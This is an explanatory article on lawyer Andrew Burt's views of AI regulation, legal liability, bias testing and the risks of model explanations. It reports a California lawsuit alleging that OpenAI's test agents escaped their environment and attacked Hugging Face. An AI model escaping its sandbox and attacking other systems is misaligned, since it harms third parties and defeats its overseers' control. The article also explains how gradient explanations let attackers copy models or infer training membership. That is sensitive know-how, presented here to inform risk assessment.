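# Andrew Burt on AI regulation, legal liability and risk

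## Andrew Burt's career and view of AI regulation

Andrew Burt is an American lawyer who advises companies on the legal risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He runs LuminosAI, which makes software for managing those risks, and has written for the New York Times, the Financial Times and Harvard Business Review. His writing on AI concerns legal liability (a person's or company's exposure to lawsuits, fines or orders for causing harm or breaking rules) and AI governance (the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides which AI systems to use and how).

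Burt graduated from Yale Law School in 2014. He worked as special adviser for policy to the head of the FBI's Cyber Division and then spent six years at the data company Immuta, according to *Andrew Burt*, a profile on the website of ZwillGen, the law firm where he is now a legal adviser. As Immuta's chief legal officer, he set up a "legal engineering" team of lawyers who worked on automating compliance for data scientists.

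In early 2020 Burt and Patrick Hall, a data scientist who is not a lawyer, founded BNH.AI (for "Burt and Hall"), a Washington law firm devoted to AI and analytics. Burt told VentureBeat that a District of Columbia rule, 5.4(b), made Washington the only place in the country where lawyers and non-lawyers could run a firm together. Both founders kept their other jobs, Burt at Immuta and Hall at the machine-learning company H2O.ai. In BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020), Burt described the firm's mission as helping organisations understand, avoid, detect and respond to the liabilities that AI creates. Most early clients came before any lawsuit to find out what could go wrong.

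The firm later renamed itself Luminos.Law, according to *Andrew Burt*, his author page at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). In April 2024 it spun off LuminosAI. Burt explained in Reuters' *New AI legal risk company Luminos.AI spins off from DC law firm* (2024) that selling the firm's in-house software widely meant hiring a full development team with investors' money, which professional rules bar law firms from taking. The new company raised $1.7 million and began with six products, including a bias calculator, automated reporting and a tool for managing legal privilege, IAPP reported. A prototype called Judicial AI drew up a "constitution" of legal standards for a model and used this constitution to train a second AI system, which then judged the model's outputs.

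ZwillGen bought Luminos.Law in January 2025 and runs it as its AI division, while Burt remains chief executive of LuminosAI. LuminosAI's 2026 announcements, listed in its *Resource Center*, concern generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and AI agents, which take actions for a user, such as sending messages or making purchases. On 24 February the company introduced a product named Lighthouse, announced a new funding round and advertised a "fully automated" governance platform for the legal risks of generative AI and agents. On 3 March it announced a governance package built with ZwillGen.

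Burt sells the services that his essays recommend. A company that follows his advice to assess its models, document the results and put lawyers in charge of the work is a likely customer for the software, the law firm or both. This does not make the advice wrong, and his knowledge of the subject presumably comes from paid work for clients. But his financial interest is a reason to compare his forecasts of growing legal burdens with the laws that legislatures later passed.

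### "Leave A.I. Alone"

Burt's best-known statement on regulation is "Leave A.I. Alone", an essay that The New York Times published in January 2018, when he was still at Immuta and the law firm did not yet exist. A few days later, the technology writer Jack Vaughan named Burt as the essay's author and summarized its argument in DataDataData's *What is the risk of AI?* (2018).

Burt's view of AI regulation rests first on the point that "AI" has no agreed meaning. Vaughan added that the word covers many different technologies. Legislators have to define what a statute applies to, and one that applies to "AI" will either sweep in ordinary software or leave companies and courts to fight over the boundary.

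Burt then turned to the history of consumer data privacy and took the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 as a model. The Act bars lenders from discriminating when they decide whether to give someone credit, and the lender is responsible whether a clerk or a computer turned the applicant down. Congress did not have to define the technology to regulate its use.

His other example was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 on the risks of the models banks rely on. These models are quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Burt admired the letter's idea of "effective challenge", which means building critical analysis into every stage of an algorithm's life, such as by examining the data that trained it and writing down the assumptions behind it. He called SR 11-7 among the most detailed attempts to govern complex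 algorithms and "one of the most overlooked". He was still making the point two years later, when he complained to VentureBeat that people discuss AI law as if they were "starting from square zero".

From these premises, Burt concluded that lawmakers should distinguish AI by its uses and write rules for the sectors that need them. The argument is strong where a sector already has a good law and a regulator who enforces it, as lending does, but weaker elsewhere. Software companies and retailers, for example, have no equivalent of the examiners who continuously supervise banks. Burt also overstated the force of SR 11-7, which was supervisory guidance, by describing it as a regulation that the Federal Reserve "enforces".

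### What became of SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a new letter, SR 26-2. The covering note, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from industry and advances in modelling, and describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

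The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the concept of effective challenge, which it defines as "critical analysis conducted by objective experts" who evaluate a model's risk and bring about changes, from development through to monitoring. These experts need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model altered, because finding a fault without being able to get it fixed does not count as effective challenge.

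Two other features of the new text fit less well with Burt's use of the old one. First, the regulators state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank's failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law caused by poor model management. Second, a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", though the guidance still covers older statistical models and other forms of AI.

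So the framework that Burt offered in 2018 as a ready answer to AI does not cover the systems for which LuminosAI now sells its platform. In Burt's partial defence, under the same footnote banks should let their existing risk practices guide the controls they choose for whatever the guidance omits, which is close to what he recommended. But he said the law already held an answer, and advice to extend an old framework by analogy is much less than that.

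### The 2021 essay on coming regulation

In April 2021 Harvard Business Review published Burt's "New AI Regulations Are Coming. Is Your Organization Ready?", an essay for companies. He started from the high failure rates of AI systems, according to a summary of the same title by Monitaur, another vendor in the field. He drew two requirements for any impact assessment from the many regulatory frameworks then in circulation. A company must document the risks that each AI system creates and describe how it has dealt with each of them. He also told companies to review their systems more often than they were used to, and more rigorously as the risk rises. Monitaur said that organisations used to one-off audits would have to change their practices considerably.

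Burt's essay "Leave A.I. Alone" was about what lawmakers should do. This later piece is about what companies should do, given what lawmakers seemed likely to do, so the two don't conflict.

The two essays also recommend similar methods. Writing down a model's risks, recording the response to each and reviewing them later is much the same discipline as effective challenge, so in 2021 Burt was in effect recommending the bank examiners' method to companies outside their supervision. His attitude to new law, however, had changed. By the time BNH.AI opened in 2020, VentureBeat found him "readily acknowledging" that AI demands a new generation of laws, though he insisted that lawyers could adapt existing precedent to much of it. The essays therefore do not contradict each other, but by the time of the second Burt had come some way towards accepting the regulation he had opposed in the first.

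### The forecast against the law of late 2026

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, nine days before the date of Burt's essay, so it was easy to predict by then that rules were coming to Europe. Their timing was harder to predict. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have begun in stages. Those for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a product, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. EU lawmakers set these later dates in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A company that began preparing for the high-risk rules when Burt's essay came out will have waited more than six and a half years for the first of them to apply. Burt did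 better on substance, because he had told companies to scale their reviews to the potential harm, and the Council describes the Act as "risk-based", with stricter rules where the potential harm is greater.

Colorado fits Burt's forecast less well. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, which required risk management and impact assessments for "high-risk" systems, much as Burt had told companies to expect. The statute never took effect. Businesses objected to its burdens, Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In April 2026, two months before the start date, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the risk-management and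 impact-assessment duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about a person's education, employment, lending, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. A company must give notice that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to explain it and the tool's role in it. The person may ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, so far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the result, and may not simply defer to the software. This review resembles effective challenge, but it happens after the decision and examines one applicant's case, whereas Burt wanted scrutiny of the model itself.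 Companies must keep compliance records for at least three years, so Burt's advice about documentation still applies. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem.

Burt's earlier worry about definitions has proved largely justified. Colorado's legislators had to exclude antivirus programs, calculators, spell-checkers and simple spreadsheets by name. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's law, apply only where a tool substantially replaces human judgement, whereas Colorado's law can cover a tool that merely assists it, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. An employer whose recruiters properly review each job applicant after software ranks them could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's. Both states regulate listed kinds of decision, as does the credit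 act Burt praised for this approach, but they cover several sectors at once.

It is uncertain whether Colorado will enforce its law in January. The order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026), which also covers replacement legislation, suspends enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on a motion that, under the order, xAI has yet to file. Lawyers disagree about when that motion is due. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the new statute, making the deadline 11 June. Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, understood that xAI would file once the attorney general had finished making rules. If Jenner & Block are right, the pause will probably last beyond 1 January, because those rules were still in draft in late October. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.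 Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise is not binding, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, instead criticises the law's many exemptions and the lack of any right for individuals to sue.

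Burt assumed in his 2021 advice that rules would accumulate, but the federal government has since tried to remove some of them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department has joined xAI's suit. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to satisfy state law risk a federal charge of deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company in Colorado could face state action if it ignores the state's law, and federal action if it changes its model's outputs to comply. EPIC has contested each of these federal moves and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's statute, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President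 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Congress could override state laws, but its attempts have failed so far, including a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. At the end of 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent. The Act is the kind of narrow law against a particular harm that Burt had asked for in 2018.

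The broader proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable models. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Colorado's law might well escape such a clause because it governs the use of AI in decisions. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would displace too much state law. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's oversight provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. This was only seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

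Congress had enacted neither proposal by early December 2026. Even if the FRONTIER Act passes, it would do little to make the 2021 forecast come true for most of the companies Burt was addressing. As introduced, it would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A bank or retailer that buys its models from one of those developers would not have to commission its own audit.

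## AI risk as a problem of legal liability

Burt's case for managing AI risk does not depend on Congress passing the FRONTIER Act or any other AI bill. Laws on discrimination, consumer protection, privacy and contract are much older than today's AI industry, and they rarely make exceptions for software. A shop that misleads its customers can break consumer protection law whether the false statement comes from a salesperson or a chatbot. A company that puts off AI governance until lawmakers act may therefore already face lawsuits and fines. Colorado's repeal of its first AI statute removed little of that exposure.

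Few lawyers would dispute this. Burt's stronger claim, that legal liability is the best available guide to which AI risks a company should measure and reduce, is harder to defend.

### Ethical principles and legal standards

In "Ethical Frameworks for AI Aren't Enough", a 2020 essay for Harvard Business Review, Burt argued that ethical principles are too vague for engineers to use. A data scientist cannot tell from a principle such as "AI should be fair" what to calculate, or what result would count as a failure. He considered legal standards more useful because engineers can measure a system against them.

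Burt wrote in *How to Fight Discrimination in AI* that companies can find such standards in American laws on credit, employment and housing, and in guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. These laws penalise intentional discrimination most heavily, and to avoid it he advised companies to keep race, gender and similar characteristics out of a model's inputs. Disparate impact, where a rule or tool that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group, is harder to prevent. Home ownership, for example, can act as a proxy for race, and a company may struggle to find and remove every such proxy.

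Ohio State University's *What is 'ethical AI' and how can companies achieve it?* shares Burt's view that law must eventually supply the benchmarks, but it also expects companies' own ethical decision-making to produce the knowledge that good legal standards require. If that is right, companies cannot skip the ethical work and wait for legal benchmarks. *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021) adds that organisations face social and ethical expectations that exceed legal standards, and will continue to because technology moves faster than regulation. The law is therefore at best a minimum, though engineers can test whether a system meets it.

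### A hiring tool and the four-fifths rule

Burt's best example of a measurable standard is the "80 percent rule", or four-fifths rule, from US employment law. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. An employer divides the disadvantaged group's selection rate by the advantaged group's. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination.

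Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, well below the guideline of 0.8, which the tool would meet if it selected 40% of the women. An engineer can calculate this ratio before the employer uses the tool on real applicants and again after every change, whereas statements of principles provide no test that is as easy to apply.

A low ratio can be due to chance, especially when there are few applicants. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool selects five men and three women, picking eight of the twenty at random would produce a gap at least that wide about 65% of the time. With a thousand applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, chance would almost never explain the gap. Even when chance is an unlikely explanation, a low ratio does not establish that the employer broke the law. A rejected applicant has traditionally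 had to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity, after which the employer can show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The applicant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, as Knappenberger (2026) explained in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*.

A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out discrimination either. A tool that selects 98% of the men and 80% of the women has a ratio of 0.82, yet it rejects women ten times as often as men.

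The ratio also doesn't explain why a gap exists. Special Publication 1270, which Burt co-wrote and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2022, divides bias in AI into systemic, statistical and human bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose ordinary practices disadvantage some groups. Statistical bias comes from unrepresentative data or flawed methods, and human bias from errors of judgement by the people who build or use a system. Any of these could produce the same ratio of 0.6, but better training data would do little to fix a gap caused by a manager who misreads the tool's scores.

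Burt acknowledged that the arithmetic does not settle what is fair. He noted that there are nearly two dozen conceptions of fairness, some of them incompatible, and cited a study by Google researchers in which easier loans for disadvantaged groups led to more defaults and lower credit scores. Under the law, engineers do not have to choose among all these conceptions, but someone still has to judge whether a gap is justified.

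### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The standard has also become less secure since Burt recommended it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that its interpretations of Title VII (the employment part of the Civil Rights Act), including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. In the office's view, an employer should be liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and require applicants to prove that the tool, not an outside factor, caused the gap. On that reading, a ratio of 0.6 would be much weaker evidence against an employer.

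Other agencies have followed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC sent its plan to withdraw the Guidelines to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency had projected a final rule for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

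But the agencies cannot repeal the statute. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the agencies point out that the Supreme Court has long treated the provision as enforceable, and they criticise the Justice Department for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a disparate-impact case that could affect employment law is on its way to the Court. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argued in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law is, for now, one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

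Burt is therefore still right that employers face liability for biased tools. But he preferred legal standards to ethical ones because engineers could work to them, and those standards are now less certain. An employer that ignores a ratio of 0.6 risks a suit from rejected applicants, but one that adjusts its tool to raise the ratio may face the Justice Department's charge that such adjustments are themselves race-based decisions.

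### What to do when an AI system fails

Burt and Hall wrote O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* in 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *What to Do When AI Fails* considers failures of every kind. Burt and Hall expected many models to falter during the pandemic because companies had trained them on data from before the lockdowns.

They wrote that an incident in ordinary software generally involves an attacker. They defined an AI incident much more broadly, as "any behavior by the model with the potential to cause harm". This can include a wrong prediction, even one the company expected. They gave several reasons for treating AI differently. A model's accuracy tends to decline as the world becomes less like its training data, even if nobody changes the code. AI systems are also so complex that a company may not be able to work out what went wrong. Some errors are normal in a statistical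 model, whereas programmers usually regard a wrong result in ordinary software as a bug.

This definition would count almost any error that matters to someone as an incident, so companies need a way to decide which ones deserve attention. Burt and Hall proposed looking at how well the company had prepared for the harm and at the incident's "materiality", a term from bank model risk management, which Burt had praised in 2018. Materiality is the impact of an error multiplied by its probability. Their example was a model that looks for tumours in medical images. A patient can die if the model misses a tumour, so the impact is high. But if radiologists who check the scans catch nine in ten of the tumours it misses, the probability of an undiagnosed cancer falls tenfold, and so does the materiality. The method works well for frequent errors that a hospital can count, but it is much less useful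 for rare disasters, because any estimate of their probability is close to a guess.

Burt and Hall gave examples of when an incident creates liability, but no general test. The FTC can hold a company responsible for a breach if its security was not "reasonable", which can cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. State and federal laws may require the company to report a breach to regulators or consumers. A company that does not know these rules can make matters worse through its response, and its insurer may refuse to pay. Burt and Hall therefore wanted lawyers involved from the start of an AI project.

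Most of the preparation they recommended is cheap compared with a lawsuit. A company should decide in advance who will respond to an incident and how, keep an inventory of its AI systems, and monitor each one for unusual behaviour. Its records should describe how each system normally behaves and what shutting it down would cost the business, because someone may have to decide quickly whether to do so. Users should be able to appeal decisions. The two also encouraged companies to report incidents so that others could learn from them, but admitted that fear of liability could make this difficult. A company that judges every step by its legal exposure has a reason not to disclose failures, even when its competitors could learn from them.

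### Liability for AI agents

An AI agent can commit a company to something before any employee has reviewed it. *The Agentic AI Liability Gap* (2025), a post signed by Luminos AI's team rather than Burt, argued that deploying agents resembles hiring staff more than installing software. A company is bound by a bad deal its human representative negotiates, and the team applied the same principle to AI agents, which can make such mistakes faster and in greater numbers. The relevant law would then include employment law, contract law and fiduciary duties (duties to act in another person's interest). The team advised companies to specify what each agent may do, track its dealings with other agents, and document their thinking about liability before deployment.

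The team also predicted that future regulations would probably hold companies accountable for gaps that predated the rules. This is doubtful because new statutes normally apply only to conduct after they take effect, so existing law gives companies a better reason to act now.

How existing law applies to AI agents is less settled than the post implies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines American law on principals (those who delegate a task) and their agents. A principal can be liable for negligent selection if it fails to take reasonable care in choosing an agent, and for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor one. It can also be vicariously liable, meaning it is liable for the agent's wrongdoing even if it did nothing wrong itself. But a legal agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and current AI agents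 cannot do so meaningfully.

Many scholars would therefore treat an AI failure as a defective product, which would put the cost on the provider. The provider is often better placed than the user to find a defect, and may be the only one who can fix it. Providers object that they cannot foresee how customers will use their systems and so cannot estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian expect contracts to divide much of the liability, once legislators and courts have made clear who bears it in the first place. A retailer that buys an agent from a large developer has good reason to read that contract closely, because it cannot work out who pays by comparing the agent to hired staff.

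### The thesis in practice: Air Canada, Pieces and OpenAI

The best-known chatbot case supports the simplest version of Burt's argument. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and linked to a page with the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the claim and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

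In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of it more than another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused a loss to Moffatt, who reasonably relied on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares.

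The Air Canada ruling is weak support for any broader legal claim. The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind courts. Air Canada sent an employee to argue the case and never produced the contract terms it relied on. It also gave no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the ruling may not concern generative AI. Still, the tribunal member did not need an AI statute to decide the case, and the reasoning would apply just as well to a more advanced system.

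The Texas attorney general acted against Pieces Technologies over claims about its AI software, which summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Four major hospitals gave it patient data. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were misleading under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Under the settlement, Pieces must explain what any accuracy figure in its advertising means and how it calculated the figure, unless an independent auditor supports the claim. This requirement lasts five years. Pieces must also tell customers about known or potential harmful uses of its products.

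Lawyers took the case as a sign that regulators can regulate AI with laws not specific to it, as in McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement*. That is fair, but no court ruled on the allegations. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and described the agreement as non-financial, according to Healthcare Dive. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A company deciding how much to spend on testing can learn from this case that it should be able to support its advertising, but not how much an injury to a patient would cost it.

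California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, involves much higher stakes. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which legislators did not write with AI in mind. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging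 Face hack*.

Much of the state's case rests on foreseeability. According to the complaint, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In 2020, Burt and Hall similarly advised companies to judge an incident partly by how far they had anticipated it. The suit adds that a company that anticipates a harm but fails to guard against it may be worse off in court than one that never foresaw it. OpenAI has responded that California is singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet decided whether testing an AI model unsafely can be a public nuisance.

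### What liability law misses

A company that thinks only about liability will tend to neglect harms it cannot be held liable for. Suppose a hundred employers use the same flawed hiring tool, and it rejects the same qualified applicant every time. Unless the flaw disadvantages a protected group, the applicant probably has no claim against any of them. California's suit shows that a state can sometimes sue on behalf of the public when individuals cannot, but an attorney general has to decide to bring the case, and California's did so only after the attack.

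Other victims have a right to sue but cannot prove what caused their loss. The most thorough reply to this objection is a legal statement on non-deliberate harm from AI, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for technology. Few cases in this area have reached the courts, and the drafters hoped to provide some early certainty, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

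The drafters concluded that English common law can handle AI. Whittaker, a member of the expert group they consulted, explains their conclusion in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* Contracts will usually determine who pays within a supply chain. Where there is no contract, careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications will probably be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm. A company that presents a chatbot as speaking for it will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation, a claim Moffatt won in Canada. A professional could also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

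To prove causation, a claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The drafters noted that courts can relax this test and ask whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage. In exceptional cases, the claimant need only show that the defendant materially increased the risk. The House of Lords allowed this for workers who had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers and could not prove whose dust had caused their cancer. A person harmed by several interacting AI systems might make a similar argument, though no court is bound to accept it.

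The drafters also acknowledged gaps. Developers of general-purpose models will mostly escape liability for uses they could not foresee. Strict liability for defective products covers robots but probably not pure software, a limit that the Law Commission plans to review. Causation remains hard to prove where an AI system's decisions are opaque. Because an AI system is not a legal person, nobody can be vicariously liable for its actions, so LuminosAI's comparison with employees fails in one important respect in England. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without being at fault, but a stranger harmed by an AI agent would generally have to prove that some person or company was careless.

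The statement "is not legally binding" (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), and a body that exists to promote English law was unlikely to find that law inadequate. But the statement's reasoning follows established doctrine and answers much of the worry about unclear causes.

None of these doctrines helps when the damage is larger than the defendant's assets. Imagine a company worth $10 billion whose AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. If it considers only its liability, it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy. A retailer with a faulty chatbot can usually afford to compensate its customers,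 but for developers of the most capable models this is a serious problem, and a strong argument for requiring precautions before anything goes wrong.

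## The risks of explaining how an AI system works

People harmed by an AI system often struggle to prove what went wrong because they cannot see how the system works. Requiring companies to explain their systems could help, but in "The AI Transparency Paradox", a December 2019 essay in Harvard Business Review, Burt warned that information about an AI system brings new risks along with its benefits. He called this the transparency paradox.

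Burt named three risks: someone can manipulate an explanation so that it misleads, published details can help attackers, and a disclosure can attract lawsuits or regulators. But in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Researchers were about to solve AI’s black box problem* (2019), he denies suggesting that "transparency isn't worth achieving". He wanted companies to weigh its risks as part of a broader risk assessment, then decide how much to reveal and to whom. He also wanted lawyers to protect the findings with legal privilege, which The Next Web criticised as replacing a technical black box with a legal one.

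### A loan refusal and its explanation

A model explanation, often generated by software, identifies the inputs that led a model to a given output. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 20 points, adds one point for each $1,000 of annual income and subtracts 15 for each missed payment. Anyone with at least 60 points gets a loan. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and one missed payment scores 20 + 50 − 15 = 55, so the lender refuses the loan.

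One kind of explanation lists how much each input contributed, here 50 points from income and minus 15 from the missed payment. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome, here an income of $55,000 or a clean payment record. If the applicant never missed a payment, they can spot the mistake from either explanation.

A gradient explanation shows how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. Here the score rises one point per $1,000 and falls 15 points per missed payment, which is the lender's whole formula except for the starting 20 points. Anyone who also knows the applicant's score can work out the starting points, since 55 − 50 + 15 = 20. A single rejected applicant could therefore pass the model to a competitor.

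All this assumes that the explanation is accurate, but explanations can mislead. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) cautions that the misuse or limitations of explanations can make harm worse.

### Copying a model from its explanations

Real models are much more complicated than this formula, but Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that gradient explanations can still reveal a simple neural network. They studied networks with one hidden layer, whose units each stay off until a weighted sum of the inputs rises above zero. As units switch on and off, they divide the possible inputs into regions. Within a region, the network behaves like the lender's formula, so its gradient is constant. At the border between two regions, one unit switches and the gradient changes by exactly that unit's weights.

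An attacker can exploit this by choosing a random line through the possible inputs and searching along it for points where the gradient jumps. Subtracting the gradient on one side of a jump from the gradient on the other gives one unit's weights, though not whether they are positive or negative. The attacker repeats the search for every unit, then solves a set of linear equations to find the signs. For a network with *h* hidden units and *d* inputs, the number of queries (requests to the model) grows roughly as *h* log *h*, regardless of *d*. With ordinary answers alone, it grows at least as fast as *h* × *d*. The difference is so large because each gradient contains *d* numbers, while an ordinary answer contains only one.

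Milli and colleagues also tried a simpler method on networks that their proof does not cover. They trained a copy to match the original's answers and gradients on up to 10,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with explanations, against 1,000 without. Copying a network of the same design trained on photographs took 100 queries instead of 10,000. With two larger networks, explanations reduced the number of queries only tenfold, and the reduction almost disappeared when the team copied one of them using the other's design.

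The explanation service in these experiments was hypothetical. The reduction in queries would matter most to a company that limits how many a customer can make, because a rival who can make 10,000 unnoticed may be able to copy the model from its ordinary answers alone.

### Finding out whose data trained a model

Explanations can also reveal whose data a company used to train a model. If the company trained the model only on one clinic's patient records, anyone who discovers that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person attended the clinic. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether explanations make this discovery possible. In their test, an attacker who already has someone's record submits it to the model and receives a prediction with an explanation.

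The attack works because a model tends to become confident about the examples it learned from, so small changes to one of those records hardly affect its answer. Each input then has little influence, and the influence scores in the explanation vary little. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if this variance falls below some threshold. The attacker can choose the threshold by training imitation models on similar data. Three of these models were enough to come close to the best possible result.

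Shokri and colleagues ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. Half the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack succeeded on the datasets of customers' purchases and Texas hospital stays. It was ineffective on two sets of images, and no better than guessing on census records and hospital records of diabetic patients.

The models' quality explains much of this difference. The Texas model was correct on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, a sign that it had partly memorised its data. The census model scored 85% on both, so there was little memorisation to detect. A company can therefore reduce the risk by training its model better, without withholding explanations.

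It is also unclear how much the explanations added. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that an explanation revealed anything more when an attacker could already calculate the model's error on a record. A lender that already publishes detailed confidence scores may therefore reduce privacy only slightly more by explaining them. Their most serious result concerned another type of explanation, which justifies a prediction by showing the training records that most influenced it. An attacker could use these records to rebuild almost the entire training set when each record had many features, and people from minorities were at particular risk.

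SmoothGrad, a technique that averages gradients over many slightly altered inputs, defeated the privacy attack but reduced the quality of the explanation. It made practically no difference in Milli and colleagues' copying experiments, so a company that adopted it to protect its customers could still have its model copied by competitors.

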